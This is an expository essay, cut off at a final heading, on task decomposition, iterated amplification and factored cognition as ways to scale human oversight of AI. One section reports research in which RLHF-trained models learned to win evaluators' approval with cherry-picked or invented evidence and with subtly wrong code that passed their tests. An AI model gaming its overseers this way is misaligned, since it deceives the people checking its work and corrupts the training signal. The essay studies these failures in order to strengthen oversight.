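# Task decomposition as a way to oversee AI, and the place of chain-of-thought prompting in it

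## Oversight, and why hard tasks make it difficult

Task decomposition is a way of overseeing AI in which someone splits a hard task into simpler subtasks, so that whoever checks the AI's work can judge the pieces when the whole is too hard to judge. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Scalable Oversight*, Grey and Segerie's chapter of the AI Safety Atlas (a textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, last updated in July 2024), describes task decomposition as a general approach to oversight and chain-of-thought prompting as one technique within it. The chapter also claims that "externalized reasoning", a phrase that could cover any reasoning a model writes down, can refer to chain-of-thought prompting alone.

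MAIA's *Control & Scalable Oversight*, a course page from an AI safety group at MIT, lists task decomposition beside debate (in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge) as a way to help overseers with tasks too complex to evaluate directly. The place of chain-of-thought prompting is less settled. *Task decomposition for scalable oversight*, a summary of a 2023 course session, counts it as a method of decomposition, while the MAIA page treats reading a model's chain of thought as a separate channel of oversight. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters because if a chain of thought is not really a decomposition, the reasons for expecting decomposition to help an overseer do not automatically apply to it.

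### Language models, training signals and overseers

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, which may be a word or a fragment of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The text the model takes as input is called its context, and it includes the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has already written. So once a model has written down a step of reasoning, that step becomes part of the input for the next one. Developers now rely on this heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains in capability to techniques that let systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

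A model gets its abilities from training, in which a procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better. CeSIA's *Oversight*, another page of the same textbook, uses "training signal" for any input that guides this learning, such as a correct label, a reward or an evaluation. In the first phase of training a language model, the signal is the next word in some existing text, which the text already contains, so nobody has to supply it. Later, people rate the model's answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to imitate those ratings, and developers then adjust the language model so that the second model rates its answers highly.

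The overseer is the person or AI system that judges a model's work, either to train it or to decide whether to rely on it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists labels, reward signals and critiques as forms the judgement may take in training. In use, the overseer decides whether to accept code, act on advice or stop an agent in the middle of a job. The overseer may also monitor the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes as a promising approach where the model's decisions are difficult to supervise directly. An overseer who wrongly accepts one output in use has one bad output to deal with, but one who makes the same kind of mistake throughout training teaches the model to produce more bad outputs of that kind.

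### Where the signal runs out

A program can determine who won a game of Go by applying the rules and counting the score, so nobody needs to understand the moves. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call this an algorithmic training signal in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Where such a signal exists, the overseer's job is almost trivial.

Summarizing a text, by contrast, has no clear, objective criteria of success, so a program can't score the result. CeSIA calls such tasks "fuzzy". A good summary is accurate, coherent and interesting, but readers disagree about how well a given summary meets these standards. People can still judge a summary of a short text, since they can read both. Other tasks are too hard for people to judge directly. Christiano and colleagues describe some tasks as "beyond human scale", with economic policy as one example. One could in principle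 grade a policy by watching the economy for several years, but training an AI this way would be very slow.

A task can be hard to oversee without being fuzzy. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to work out which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of records. Much of that task may have definite right answers, but checking the model's answers could mean redoing the work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give other reasons why a person may be unable to evaluate a result: it may be extremely technical, like machine code, or its effects may come late, as with a new gene in an existing ecosystem. Speed is another obstacle, and it matters more as models act on their own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human supervision scales badly when an agent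 acts faster than a person can review.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training goes ahead even though overseers can only partly check the work. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and could see the model's choice and supporting argument. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers trained models against automatic stand-ins for human approval, then compared people's verdicts on outputs from before and after training.

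Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, and their overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. On programming, wrongful acceptance rose by 18.3 points. Evaluators tended to write a few simple tests per program, and after training the model produced partly incorrect programs that passed all of them. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to current systems. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because this kind of training rewards approval even when the approved answer is wrong.

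Help can still improve a hurried overseer's judgments, though. Bowman and colleagues used questions from the same reading collection, with a five-minute limit, and let participants question an unreliable AI assistant in a chat. On these and on specialized exam questions, people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. These figures come from eight people, after the researchers excluded two others who did too well without help. The two experiments differ in the model, the interface and what the evaluators could ask, so comparing them does not show what caused the difference in results. The comparison does suggest that what a person can oversee depends on the help available as well as on the task.

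Scalable oversight is the problem of finding help for overseers that keeps working as models improve. Bowman and colleagues define it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to the task. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says that a solution must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses. Task decomposition is one of several proposals, and the field is still mostly research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

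### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of this research relies on the assumption that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues write that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Sudoku is the standard example. Filling in the grid can take a long search, while checking a finished grid means looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

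Leike and colleagues, like CeSIA, draw support from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that NP is the larger class, in which case some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. This gives the assumption only limited support, because NP by definition excludes problems whose solutions can't be checked quickly. Even a proof that P and NP differ would leave open whether an economic policy or a summary of a novel can be checked quickly.

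Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking whether "yes" is right takes the same work as answering the question. They argue that the assumption holds again if the overseer also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The reading experiment of Wen and colleagues complicates that argument. Its evaluators faced a two-way choice and received an explanation, but after training the explanations included cherry-picked and invented evidence.

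There are also formal reasons to doubt that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If a question has many right answers, whoever produces one can choose an easy one, but the checker has to handle whichever answer is given. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example with graphs (networks of points and lines). Drawing two graphs with different structures is trivial, but deciding whether an arbitrary pair differ in structure can be hard. The paper calls that decision NP-hard, which nobody has proved, but the example doesn't depend on that claim. Checking is harder still when there is an opponent. CeSIA notes that in software security, an attacker needs only one hole, while the person verifying the program must rule out all of them.

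Evidence on whether language models check work better than they produce it is mixed. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models each wrote solutions to difficult maths problems and then graded their own steps. They consistently agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right, which the paper presents as grounds for some optimism. But this shows only that their grading was better than blanket approval, since a model that approved all its steps would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a worse case, in which copies of one model both write and grade competition proofs, and the process can settle on a deeply flawed proof that the grader accepts almost in full. For plain facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that the advantage of checking is robust only within a certain range of exposure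 to the facts in training.

It seems best to establish whether checking is easier for each task and checker. Sudoku has explicit rules and a fixed number of places to look for errors, but a persuasive argument about a passage the checker has no time to read has neither.

### Outcome oversight and process oversight

An overseer also has a choice about what to check. Outcome oversight judges only the final answer. Process oversight judges the steps that led to it, including the last step, which states the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school-level problems, and one of their examples shows the difference well. (They picked it as a bad case, from a model whose training had rewarded final answers only.)

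In the problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then states that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and gives the correct final answer, 12.

An overseer who looks only at outcomes accepts this solution, and training then rewards the false sentence as much as the sound arithmetic around it. Checking the process instead means accepting the opening step and rejecting the one about days. Uesato and colleagues had human annotators do essentially this by marking the first step with a major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted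 as incorrect.

Getting a model to write out its steps does not by itself amount to process oversight. All the models in that comparison wrote reasoning, and the researchers supervised some of them on the final answer alone. The written steps give an overseer something to judge, and whether anyone judges them is a separate decision. (Whether they reflect the computation that produced the answer is a further question again.)

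Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Their example of the first situation is computer chip design, where a program can optimize a layout for measured power consumption and area, but overseeing the design process would require expert knowledge of chip layout. Judging steps takes expert work even in mathematics. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats checking final answers as largely a matter of matching formats, but for proofs it bases all its primary results on grading by human experts and presents an automatic grader as a reasonable proxy.

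An outcome check misses more when a model can easily reach the right answer by a wrong route. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared answers with reasoning on a standard set of maths problems and found mismatches to be extremely rare for every model tested, because a bad argument seldom produces the right number by luck. When models had to say which of two responses was better, they often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique, because it is easy to pick the right one of two options by luck. The conditions are much the same in Leike and colleagues' exception for yes-or-no questions. When an answer carries little information, an overseer who judges it learns little about the work behind it.

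An overseer who checks individual steps has to judge whether one line holds up, rather than whether a whole solution is right. The same approach might work on tasks without lines of arithmetic, if an overseer who cannot judge the whole can still judge the pieces. Someone who cannot say which laws a company broke, given hundreds of pages, may be able to say whether one payment fell under one rule. Christiano and colleagues propose building a training signal for complex tasks by splitting them, with AI assistance, into simpler tasks that a human or algorithm can already provide a signal for. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition* gives the same rationale, that simpler tasks are easier both to supply with a training signal and to verify. Leike and colleagues imagine a user judging a fantasy novel by combining reports from assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters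 develop.

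## What task decomposition is

Task decomposition consists of three operations: splitting a task into subtasks, solving each subtask, and recombining the answers into an answer to the original task. If q is the task and q₁, …, qₖ are the subtasks, the operations look like this:

- Split: q → q₁, …, qₖ
- Solve: qᵢ → aᵢ, for each subtask
- Recombine: q, a₁, …, aₖ → a

Here aᵢ is the answer to subtask qᵢ, and a is the answer to q. Recombination requires q as well as the subanswers, because how to combine them depends on the original task. For example, the same reports on a novel's plot and grammar would be combined differently for a review than for a list of corrections.

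If a subtask is still too hard, the same procedure applies to it. Someone splits q₃ into smaller subtasks, solves those, and recombines their answers into a₃. Repeating this produces a tree, with the original task at the root and the directly solvable tasks at the leaves. If A(q) is the answer that the whole procedure gives to q, then:

- A(q) = Solve(q), if q is easy enough
- A(q) = Recombine(q, A(q₁), …, A(qₖ)), otherwise

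The procedure ends only if the subtasks keep getting easier. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) therefore defines decomposition so that each subtask must be simpler than its parent. The definition also requires that having the answers to the subtasks would help a person provide a training signal for the parent. Without that second condition, splitting a program into single lines would count as a decomposition, even though a reviewer who understood every line might still not know whether the program worked. In one of the paper's examples, a research report on climate change interventions leads to a request for the most promising interventions, and then to questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste.

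Wu and colleagues use two operations instead of the three listed above. "Decompose" means asking for answers to simpler tasks, and "Respond" means answering a task using whatever subanswers are available, possibly none, so it covers both solving and recombining. Separating solving from recombining is useful for oversight because an overseer checks a subtask solved directly against source material, but checks a recombined answer against the subanswers it combines.

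CeSIA lists three properties of a good decomposition. Recursive decomposability means the task can be split repeatedly until the pieces reach some minimum difficulty. Independence, or modularity, means solvers can complete the subtasks in parallel, without relying on each other or on the overall task. Composability means the solutions fit together into a coherent solution to the original problem.

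Just before this list, CeSIA warns that the parts "may not always be independently solvable or reusable". This seems to conflict with its opening definition, which describes components that can be addressed independently. The most sensible reading is that independence is a goal that a decomposition can meet to varying degrees. If so, a method whose steps depend on one another may still be a decomposition, though not an ideal one.

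### A worked example

Summarizing a book is the usual example. Suppose a program cuts a book of 120,000 words into 200 chunks of 600 words, and a model summarizes each chunk in 100 words. The program then gives the model six summaries at a time to merge into a new 100-word summary, and repeats this until only one summary is left.

| Stage | Calls to the model | Input to each call | Total output |
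|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize chunks | 200 | 600 words of the book | 20,000 words |
| First merge | 34 | up to six summaries | 3,400 words |
| Second merge | 6 | up to six summaries | 600 words |
| Final merge | 1 | six summaries | 100 words |

That makes 241 calls. To check any one of them, an overseer reads at most about 600 words of input and a 100-word summary.

Checking every call means reading 144,000 words of input, a fifth more than the book itself. But many people can share that reading, or one person can check a random sample, and none of them needs to hold the whole book in mind. Decomposition also makes individual claims quick to trace. If a sentence in the final summary comes from a single chunk, an overseer can follow it back to that chunk through four calls and about 2,400 words of input.

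### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built a system like this on GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 chunks of roughly 600 tokens, at chapter boundaries and other natural breaks where possible. The model summarized each chunk, then merged the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 at the first level and up to eight at higher levels. Three levels of merging typically produced a summary of the whole book.

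A passage from late in a book may make little sense without what came before, so the researchers also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as would fit. This helped, but it made later subtasks depend on earlier ones. CeSIA uses this study to illustrate decomposition, but the study only partly meets CeSIA's requirement that subtasks be independent.

The researchers first paid labelers to write summaries for individual tasks in the tree and trained the model to imitate them. Labelers then compared pairs of model-written summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons for RLHF. Labelers judging a merged summary looked only at the summaries that went into it, not the passages behind them. This saved a lot of time, because a labeler took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, which together is more than 50 times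 as long as one subtask.

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-review site Goodreads, because GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. Two labelers read each whole book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

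The book summaries were also rated well below the model's work on any individual subtask, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating at successive levels of the tree. Many summaries read like lists of events. The model confused characters and assigned actions to the wrong people, and one summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. The model also summarized a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal because it couldn't see the surrounding chapter, which makes clear that the man asking for the heroine's hand wants a dance.

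Training on the upper levels of the tree went badly too. Models trained on only one merge per book and the chunks beneath it did about as well as those trained on the whole tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. But they noticed that labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor subanswers also made the training signal for the next level worse.

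Some of this may be a limit of decomposition itself. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which love or resentment builds up through small details, each too minor to include in its chapter's summary. The final summary could then omit a theme that dominates the novel. *AGISF Week 4*, the 2023 course summary, also suggests that missing the high-level plot may reflect a general limitation of the approach. But the study can't separate the effect of decomposition from the effects of a weak model and of the rule that labelers ignore the original text. The researchers thought fewer errors might have accumulated if labelers could consult the book when the summaries were confusing. They didn't try this, partly because their models could take in so little text.

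### Models that can read the whole book

Chunk-and-merge summaries soon stopped needing special training. *BooookScore* (2023) produced them by prompting alone, and compared them with incremental updating, in which the model revises one running summary after each chunk. Later models could take in a million tokens, enough for almost any novel, so most books no longer had to be split for technical reasons.

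Whole-book summaries are not reliably good, however. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had two such models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, summarize 25 literary classics, both from the full text and from memory. For each book, a judge compared five summaries of each kind, giving a score from −25 (the full-text summary was always better) to +25 (the memory summary was always better). The full-text summaries were judged better for most books, often with scores below −20. But *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book in the set, scored above +20 for some combinations of writer and judge, and *Ulysses* had a positive score for most combinations.

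A model can have every word of a book in its context and still write a less complete summary than it would from memory. The same two models judged the summaries, and they were asked about completeness rather than accuracy, but a manual check of samples from four of the unusual books generally matched their verdicts. The experiment had no chunk-and-merge condition, so it doesn't show whether splitting the books would have worked better. Newer models may also make better use of long texts.

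Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, did compare the two approaches, on court documents and recent novels averaging well over 100,000 tokens. They warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's fabrications, so they bring passages from the source back in at each merge, alongside the summaries or in place of them. Some version of this beat both plain merging and a single prompt on almost every measure. The single prompt was at a disadvantage because the model could take only 128,000 tokens, and the researchers had to cut off whatever didn't fit. The comparison with plain merging is fairer, and it supports the earlier hunch that merges go better when the model has the original text.

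People still split books for both writing and checking. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses chunks of 2,048 tokens for books that exceed a model's context. *FABLES* (2024) divides the summaries instead: its researchers had people assess 3,158 separate claims from model-written summaries of 26 books, at a cost of $5,200. They found that the summaries left out crucial elements of the story and gave too much weight to the end of the book. (The GPT-3 summaries had leaned towards the beginning.)

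*LongNovel* (2026), a set of test cases for detecting false statements in summaries of novels, reports that larger context windows have not solved the problem. To prepare reference summaries of the Chinese novels, the researchers gave human annotators sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One person drafted each summary and two others revised it. One of the detection methods they tested also splits the task, matching short segments of a summary with passages of the novel and accepting the summary only if every segment passes.

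Longer context windows let a model take in a whole book at once, which removes one reason for splitting it. The other reason remains, because a person still needs about 12 hours to read a book.

### Where an overseer can look

An overseer can check the split, the individual subanswers or the recombination. Each of these checks has its own blind spots.

To check the split, the overseer asks whether good answers to q₁, …, qₖ would be enough to answer q. For a book, a program can do part of this check by confirming that every word is in some chunk. But even a split that covers every word can lose something that no single chunk contains, such as the slow build-up of resentment in a novel. Checking is much harder when the subtasks are questions, because the overseer can notice a missing question only by thinking of it. In the earlier case of a company's legal violations, a list of questions about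 tax and employment law may look complete to an overseer who doesn't know that the company also needed an environmental permit.

Checking a subanswer means comparing aᵢ with qᵢ and the material that came with it. This is the easiest check, because everything relevant fits on a page or two. It should catch an invented event or a speech attributed to the wrong character. It may not catch the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, because an overseer who sees only that passage has no more reason than the model to think of a dance.

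At the recombination step, the overseer checks whether the answer a follows from the subanswers. The overseer may find that two subanswers contradict each other, or that the merge dropped the most important one. But this check takes the subanswers as given. Once the marriage proposal is in the summary of a passage, a faithful merge will repeat it, and an overseer who compares the merge only with its inputs should approve it. The overseer also can't notice that an earlier summary left out a detail. Wu and colleagues' labelers were in this position during training, and approving each merge did not give them a good summary of the book.

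The overseer can partly avoid this problem by checking claims in the final answer against the source text instead of relying on the intermediate summaries. This doesn't reveal omissions, because there is no claim to trace. To find those, the overseer has to read lower in the tree without knowing where to look.

### Who does the splitting

In the book example, a developer decided how to split the task before the model saw any text. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use extra computation on each answer, calls this human-only decomposition. It suits work with a well-known procedure. One system in the survey follows the traditional stages of software development, from design through coding and review to testing. The developer can also guard against known weaknesses by adding steps, such as having the model recheck its answer or remove irrelevant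 information from the question. The drawback is that the same steps apply to every input, even when they don't fit.

A model can instead decide how to split each task when it receives it. Yang and colleagues give the example of least-to-most prompting, in which a model first breaks a question into simpler ones. This approach is more flexible but less dependable, because the model may skip a necessary subtask or add irrelevant ones. Developers often compromise by setting the outline and letting the model fill in the details. For example, a system that looks up documents before answering may have two fixed stages, search and answer, while the model decides how many searches to run and what to search for.

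An overseer can examine a developer's split once, at length, because it stays the same from one task to the next, and can then focus on whether it suits each new task. When a model makes a new split for each task, the overseer has to check every one. The model may also be most likely to miss a subtask when the overseer is likely to miss it too.

A developer can also train a model to split tasks. CeSIA describes splitting as a task in its own right. People could do it at first, and models could learn from their example. Wu and colleagues hoped that learned splits might ease some of their problems with missing context, but doubted that they would solve the problem of details spread thinly through a book. They considered it an open question whether learning good splits is feasible for hard real-world tasks.

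### Training a model on the recombined answers

Christiano and colleagues turned decomposition from a way of answering one question at a time into a training method they call iterated amplification. It starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that is not yet very useful. Given a question Q, the person thinks of a helpful subquestion Q₁ and gets an answer A₁ from X. After several such exchanges, the person writes a final answer A. The researchers write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this combination of a person and several copies of the model.

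The next step is to train X on the pair (Q, A), without the subquestions. X learns to produce on its own an answer that previously required a person and several copies of X. The improved X then helps the person with harder questions, and training continues on those answers. Nobody needs to know the right answers to the hard questions in advance. The only guidance comes from how the person chooses subquestions and combines their answers.

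In one of the paper's five test tasks, the model receives a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another (or to itself), and has to say where an item x ends up after many applications of the rule. To find σ¹²(x), the result of twelve applications, H first asks X for y = σ⁶(x) and then for σ⁶(y). The second subquestion depends on the answer to the first, so this decomposition isn't independent either.

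At the start of training, X answers at random, so these subquestions are useless. But H can look up single applications of the rule and use them to work out two or three applications without X's help. Once X has learned those, H can use it to reach four to seven applications, and once X has learned those, eight to fifteen. The range keeps doubling until X can handle 63 applications in one go.

The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network and evaluating long chains of definitions. On all five, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. Ordinary training took tens of millions of examples with correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task. To keep that number low, the researchers trained another model to imitate H's choices of subquestions and final answers. That model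 did most of the splitting, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

These results provide little evidence about real work, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A hand-written algorithm stood in for H, and every task had a known method of solution. The experiments therefore show that the training process can be stable and efficient when good splits are available, but not whether people can find them for tasks like economic policy.

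The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues' main example is a choice between two designs for a transit system. Different copies of X could estimate the construction costs, forecast how many people would travel, and look for groups that a design would serve badly, while the person decides how much each consideration should count. The split needn't be efficient, because X can still learn from the result even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

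*AGISF Week 4* raises doubts about how far task decomposition can go. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an online game against a large team of amateurs coordinated by grandmasters. The course summary takes this as a sign that good judgment can matter more than the number of people working on a problem. It also gives the moon landing as a counterexample, since no individual could have managed it alone. Kasparov's win is weaker evidence than it looks, because amplification only requires the team to play better than its members would separately and to keep improving as they learn, not to beat a champion. The game is better evidence against expecting amplification to reach any level of ability.

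The more immediate difficulty for an overseer is that, once trained, X gives its answer with no subanswers to inspect. Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after training, and say that X will generally not follow the procedure that produced its training data. They regard this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that keeps using the slower process during training, with a person examining the model itself at intervals with the model's help.

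Wu and colleagues present their book summaries as an instance of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They did not train a single model to summarize a whole book directly, which would have required a very large context window that their models lacked. Models now have such windows, so a developer could train a model this way, but readers would then lose the tree that let them trace a sentence in the summary back to its chapter.

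## What it means for subtasks to be handled independently

CeSIA's definition of independence combines two requirements, and an overseer has reason to add a third. "Independent" may mean any of these:

- Isolation: the solver works in an isolated context, which holds the subtask and whatever it needs, but not the original task or the other subtasks.
- No dependency: the solver doesn't need the answer to any other subtask.
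- Separate checking: an overseer can judge the answer without looking at the other subtasks or their answers.

CeSIA asks that solvers work in parallel and without relying on each other, which rules out dependencies between them. It also asks for isolation, meaning that solvers shouldn't rely on the overall task. The definition doesn't mention checking, even though easier verification is one of CeSIA's reasons for splitting tasks.

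### Two products and a sum

The three meanings come apart even in school arithmetic. One way to work out 17 × 24 + 38 × 12 is to split it into two products and a sum:

- 17 × 24 = 408
- 38 × 12 = 456
- 408 + 456 = 864

(The sum is the recombination step, but somebody has to do it, so it can count as a subtask too.)

Neither product depends on the other, so two people in separate rooms could work them out at the same time. The sum depends on both, so nobody can start on it until both answers are in. But someone given only a slip of paper that reads "408 + 456" can still do the sum in isolation, without knowing that the numbers came from multiplications. A subtask that depends on an earlier one can be done in isolation as long as someone writes the earlier answer into it. Likewise, in the permutation task of Christiano and colleagues, whoever works out σ⁶(y) doesn't need to know where y came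 from.

Suppose one person works out both products on a single sheet, with the whole expression at the top. Neither product depends on the other, but they are no longer isolated, so she might copy a digit from the first into the second by mistake. A language model that writes both products in one context, as in a chain of thought, could make a similar mistake, because the first product is part of its input when it writes the second.

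An overseer can check each of the three lines separately, no matter who did the work or how many sheets they used. But a correct sum doesn't guarantee a correct final answer, just as a faithful merge doesn't fix faulty summaries. If the first worker returns 508 instead of 408, the last slip reads "508 + 456", and 964 is the right answer to that slip. Someone who could see the whole expression might notice the mistake, since 17 × 24 has to be less than 20 × 24, which is 480. Isolation therefore removes one chance to catch the mistake, but it makes the mistake easy to locate because only the first slip is wrong.

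Dependencies also affect how long the work takes. The 200-chunk book in the earlier example needs 241 calls to the model. If no summary depends on its neighbours, a developer with enough copies of the model can finish in four rounds, one for each level of the tree. But Wu and colleagues passed earlier summaries forward within each level, and if every summary has to wait for the one before it, the same book takes 203 rounds. Their general procedure, unlike the fixed one for books, produces only one subtask at a time so that later subtasks can depend on the answers to earlier ones.

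### A chapter whose point comes later

Arithmetic is an easy case because a short note can hold everything that matters. Wu and colleagues give mystery novels as a hard case, because a detail may turn out to be important only much later. For example, a guest might refuse sugar in her tea in chapter 3, and chapter 20 might reveal that the poison was in the sugar bowl.

Isolating this subtask is easy, since a model can be given only chapter 3 and write a 100-word summary of it. The summary will probably leave out the sugar, and an overseer who has read only chapter 3 will probably approve it, because the sugar doesn't seem important in that chapter. Leaving it out is a serious omission in a summary of the whole novel, but nobody can see that without chapter 20. So an overseer can't check the summary separately, at least for whether it contains what matters.

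Whether a subtask depends on other subtasks can depend on how it is worded. "Summarize chapter 3" can be done from that chapter alone, but "Summarize what matters in chapter 3 for the rest of the book" requires knowing what happens in chapter 20. A chunk-and-merge procedure gives the first instruction and then uses the result as if it had given the second. The subtasks look independent only because an easier question has replaced the one that needed answering.

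Passing summaries forward doesn't solve this, because the model would need to know what happens in chapter 20 when it summarizes chapter 3. By the time it reaches chapter 20, the summary of chapter 3 has already left out the sugar. *BooookScore* presents incremental updating as a response to chunk summaries that lack complete context, but the running summary also carries information only forward, so it can lose the same detail. Ou and Lapata bring source passages back at each merge, which looks more promising. However, the passages are about as long as the summaries they accompany, and the higher levels choose from passages already selected at the level below, so later merges can't recover the sentence about sugar if it isn't selected at the first level.

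A second pass could work. After reaching chapter 20, the model (or a person) asks a new question, "Who refused sugar in chapter 3?" This subtask still depends on chapter 20, since nobody would have thought to ask the question earlier, but the dependency is now part of the question, where people can see it. A solver can answer the question using only chapter 3, and an overseer can check the answer against the same few pages. Knowing which questions to ask is still difficult.

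A subtask that doesn't depend on any other can still fail because the model lacks context. The model misread the proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* because it hadn't seen the surrounding text of the chapter, not because it needed the answer to another subtask. A larger chunk might have fixed the error.

### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organization, defines factored cognition on its project page, *Factored Cognition*, as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The research programme is about how far these tasks can be isolated from one another. Ought asks whether one can solve difficult problems by "composing small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who don't know the big picture.

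The page explains the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but can't learn enough of an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a specialist question about it. In the experiment, the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. This gives about 25 hours of thinking in total. If each copy can call on 100 copies of its own, the total rises to about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The hypothesis is that a tree of copies like this can do work that would otherwise need one person to concentrate on a problem for a long time. Since no one in the tree works for more than 15 minutes, the hypothesis fails for any problem that can't be split into 15-minute tasks.

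In the design Ought was working on in 2018, each worker received one question in their own workspace. They could answer it or send subquestions to other workers, who each saw only the subquestion they were sent. A question could include a pointer to something too large to copy, such as a book. A worker could open the pointer or pass it on to someone else. Only questions, answers and pointers passed between workspaces.

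This design isolates workers from each other but allows many dependencies between their subtasks. A worker might first ask, "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask someone else to carry out that approach. The second request can't be written until the first is answered. So "mostly independent" is best understood as a claim about context, meaning that workers know little about each other's tasks.

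Part of the reason for keeping workers so ignorant is training data. Ought wanted to train models to imitate how people deliberate, and the only concrete way it knew to record this was to have people take explicit actions in narrow contexts. A short contribution with all its inputs on the page makes a usable training example, unlike ten years of one person's thought. This reason applies when the model learns the individual steps, but less so when it learns to go straight from a question to the final answer, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

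For oversight, the more important reason to isolate subtasks is that a reviewer can see more of the reasoning. Someone who works on a problem for a month builds up an understanding that they never write down, so a reviewer can't inspect it. If a series of people each have 15 minutes and one question, they can contribute to each other's work only through messages. Ought hoped that any bad result would then require a series of steps that people had endorsed. People can still endorse bad steps, but an overseer has a complete record of what the workers passed to each other. Ought's 2022 tutorial, the *Factored Cognition* primer, describes factored cognition as a prerequisite for making a language model's reasoning explicit so that people can supervise it more easily.

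The drawback is that some understanding may have to be built by one person over a long time. For example, a reader who reaches a problem halfway through a maths textbook has usually solved dozens of simpler ones, and has acquired concepts and habits that make the new one manageable. A worker with 15 minutes has none of these concepts or habits, and it isn't obvious how others could pass them on in writing.

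A relay programming experiment, which Ought lists among its resources on factored cognition, showed how much handovers can hinder work. In late 2018, 103 volunteers took turns on mathematical puzzles that would each have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone. Each player had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, of 41 players, a one-line bug remained at the end because ten minutes was too short to find it.

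The volunteers were inexperienced and many puzzles attracted only a few players, so the low success rate is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players also weren't isolated in Ought's sense, because they inherited the whole problem and everyone's notes, which sometimes took the full ten minutes to read. One player recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

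### Tasks that have to run in sequence

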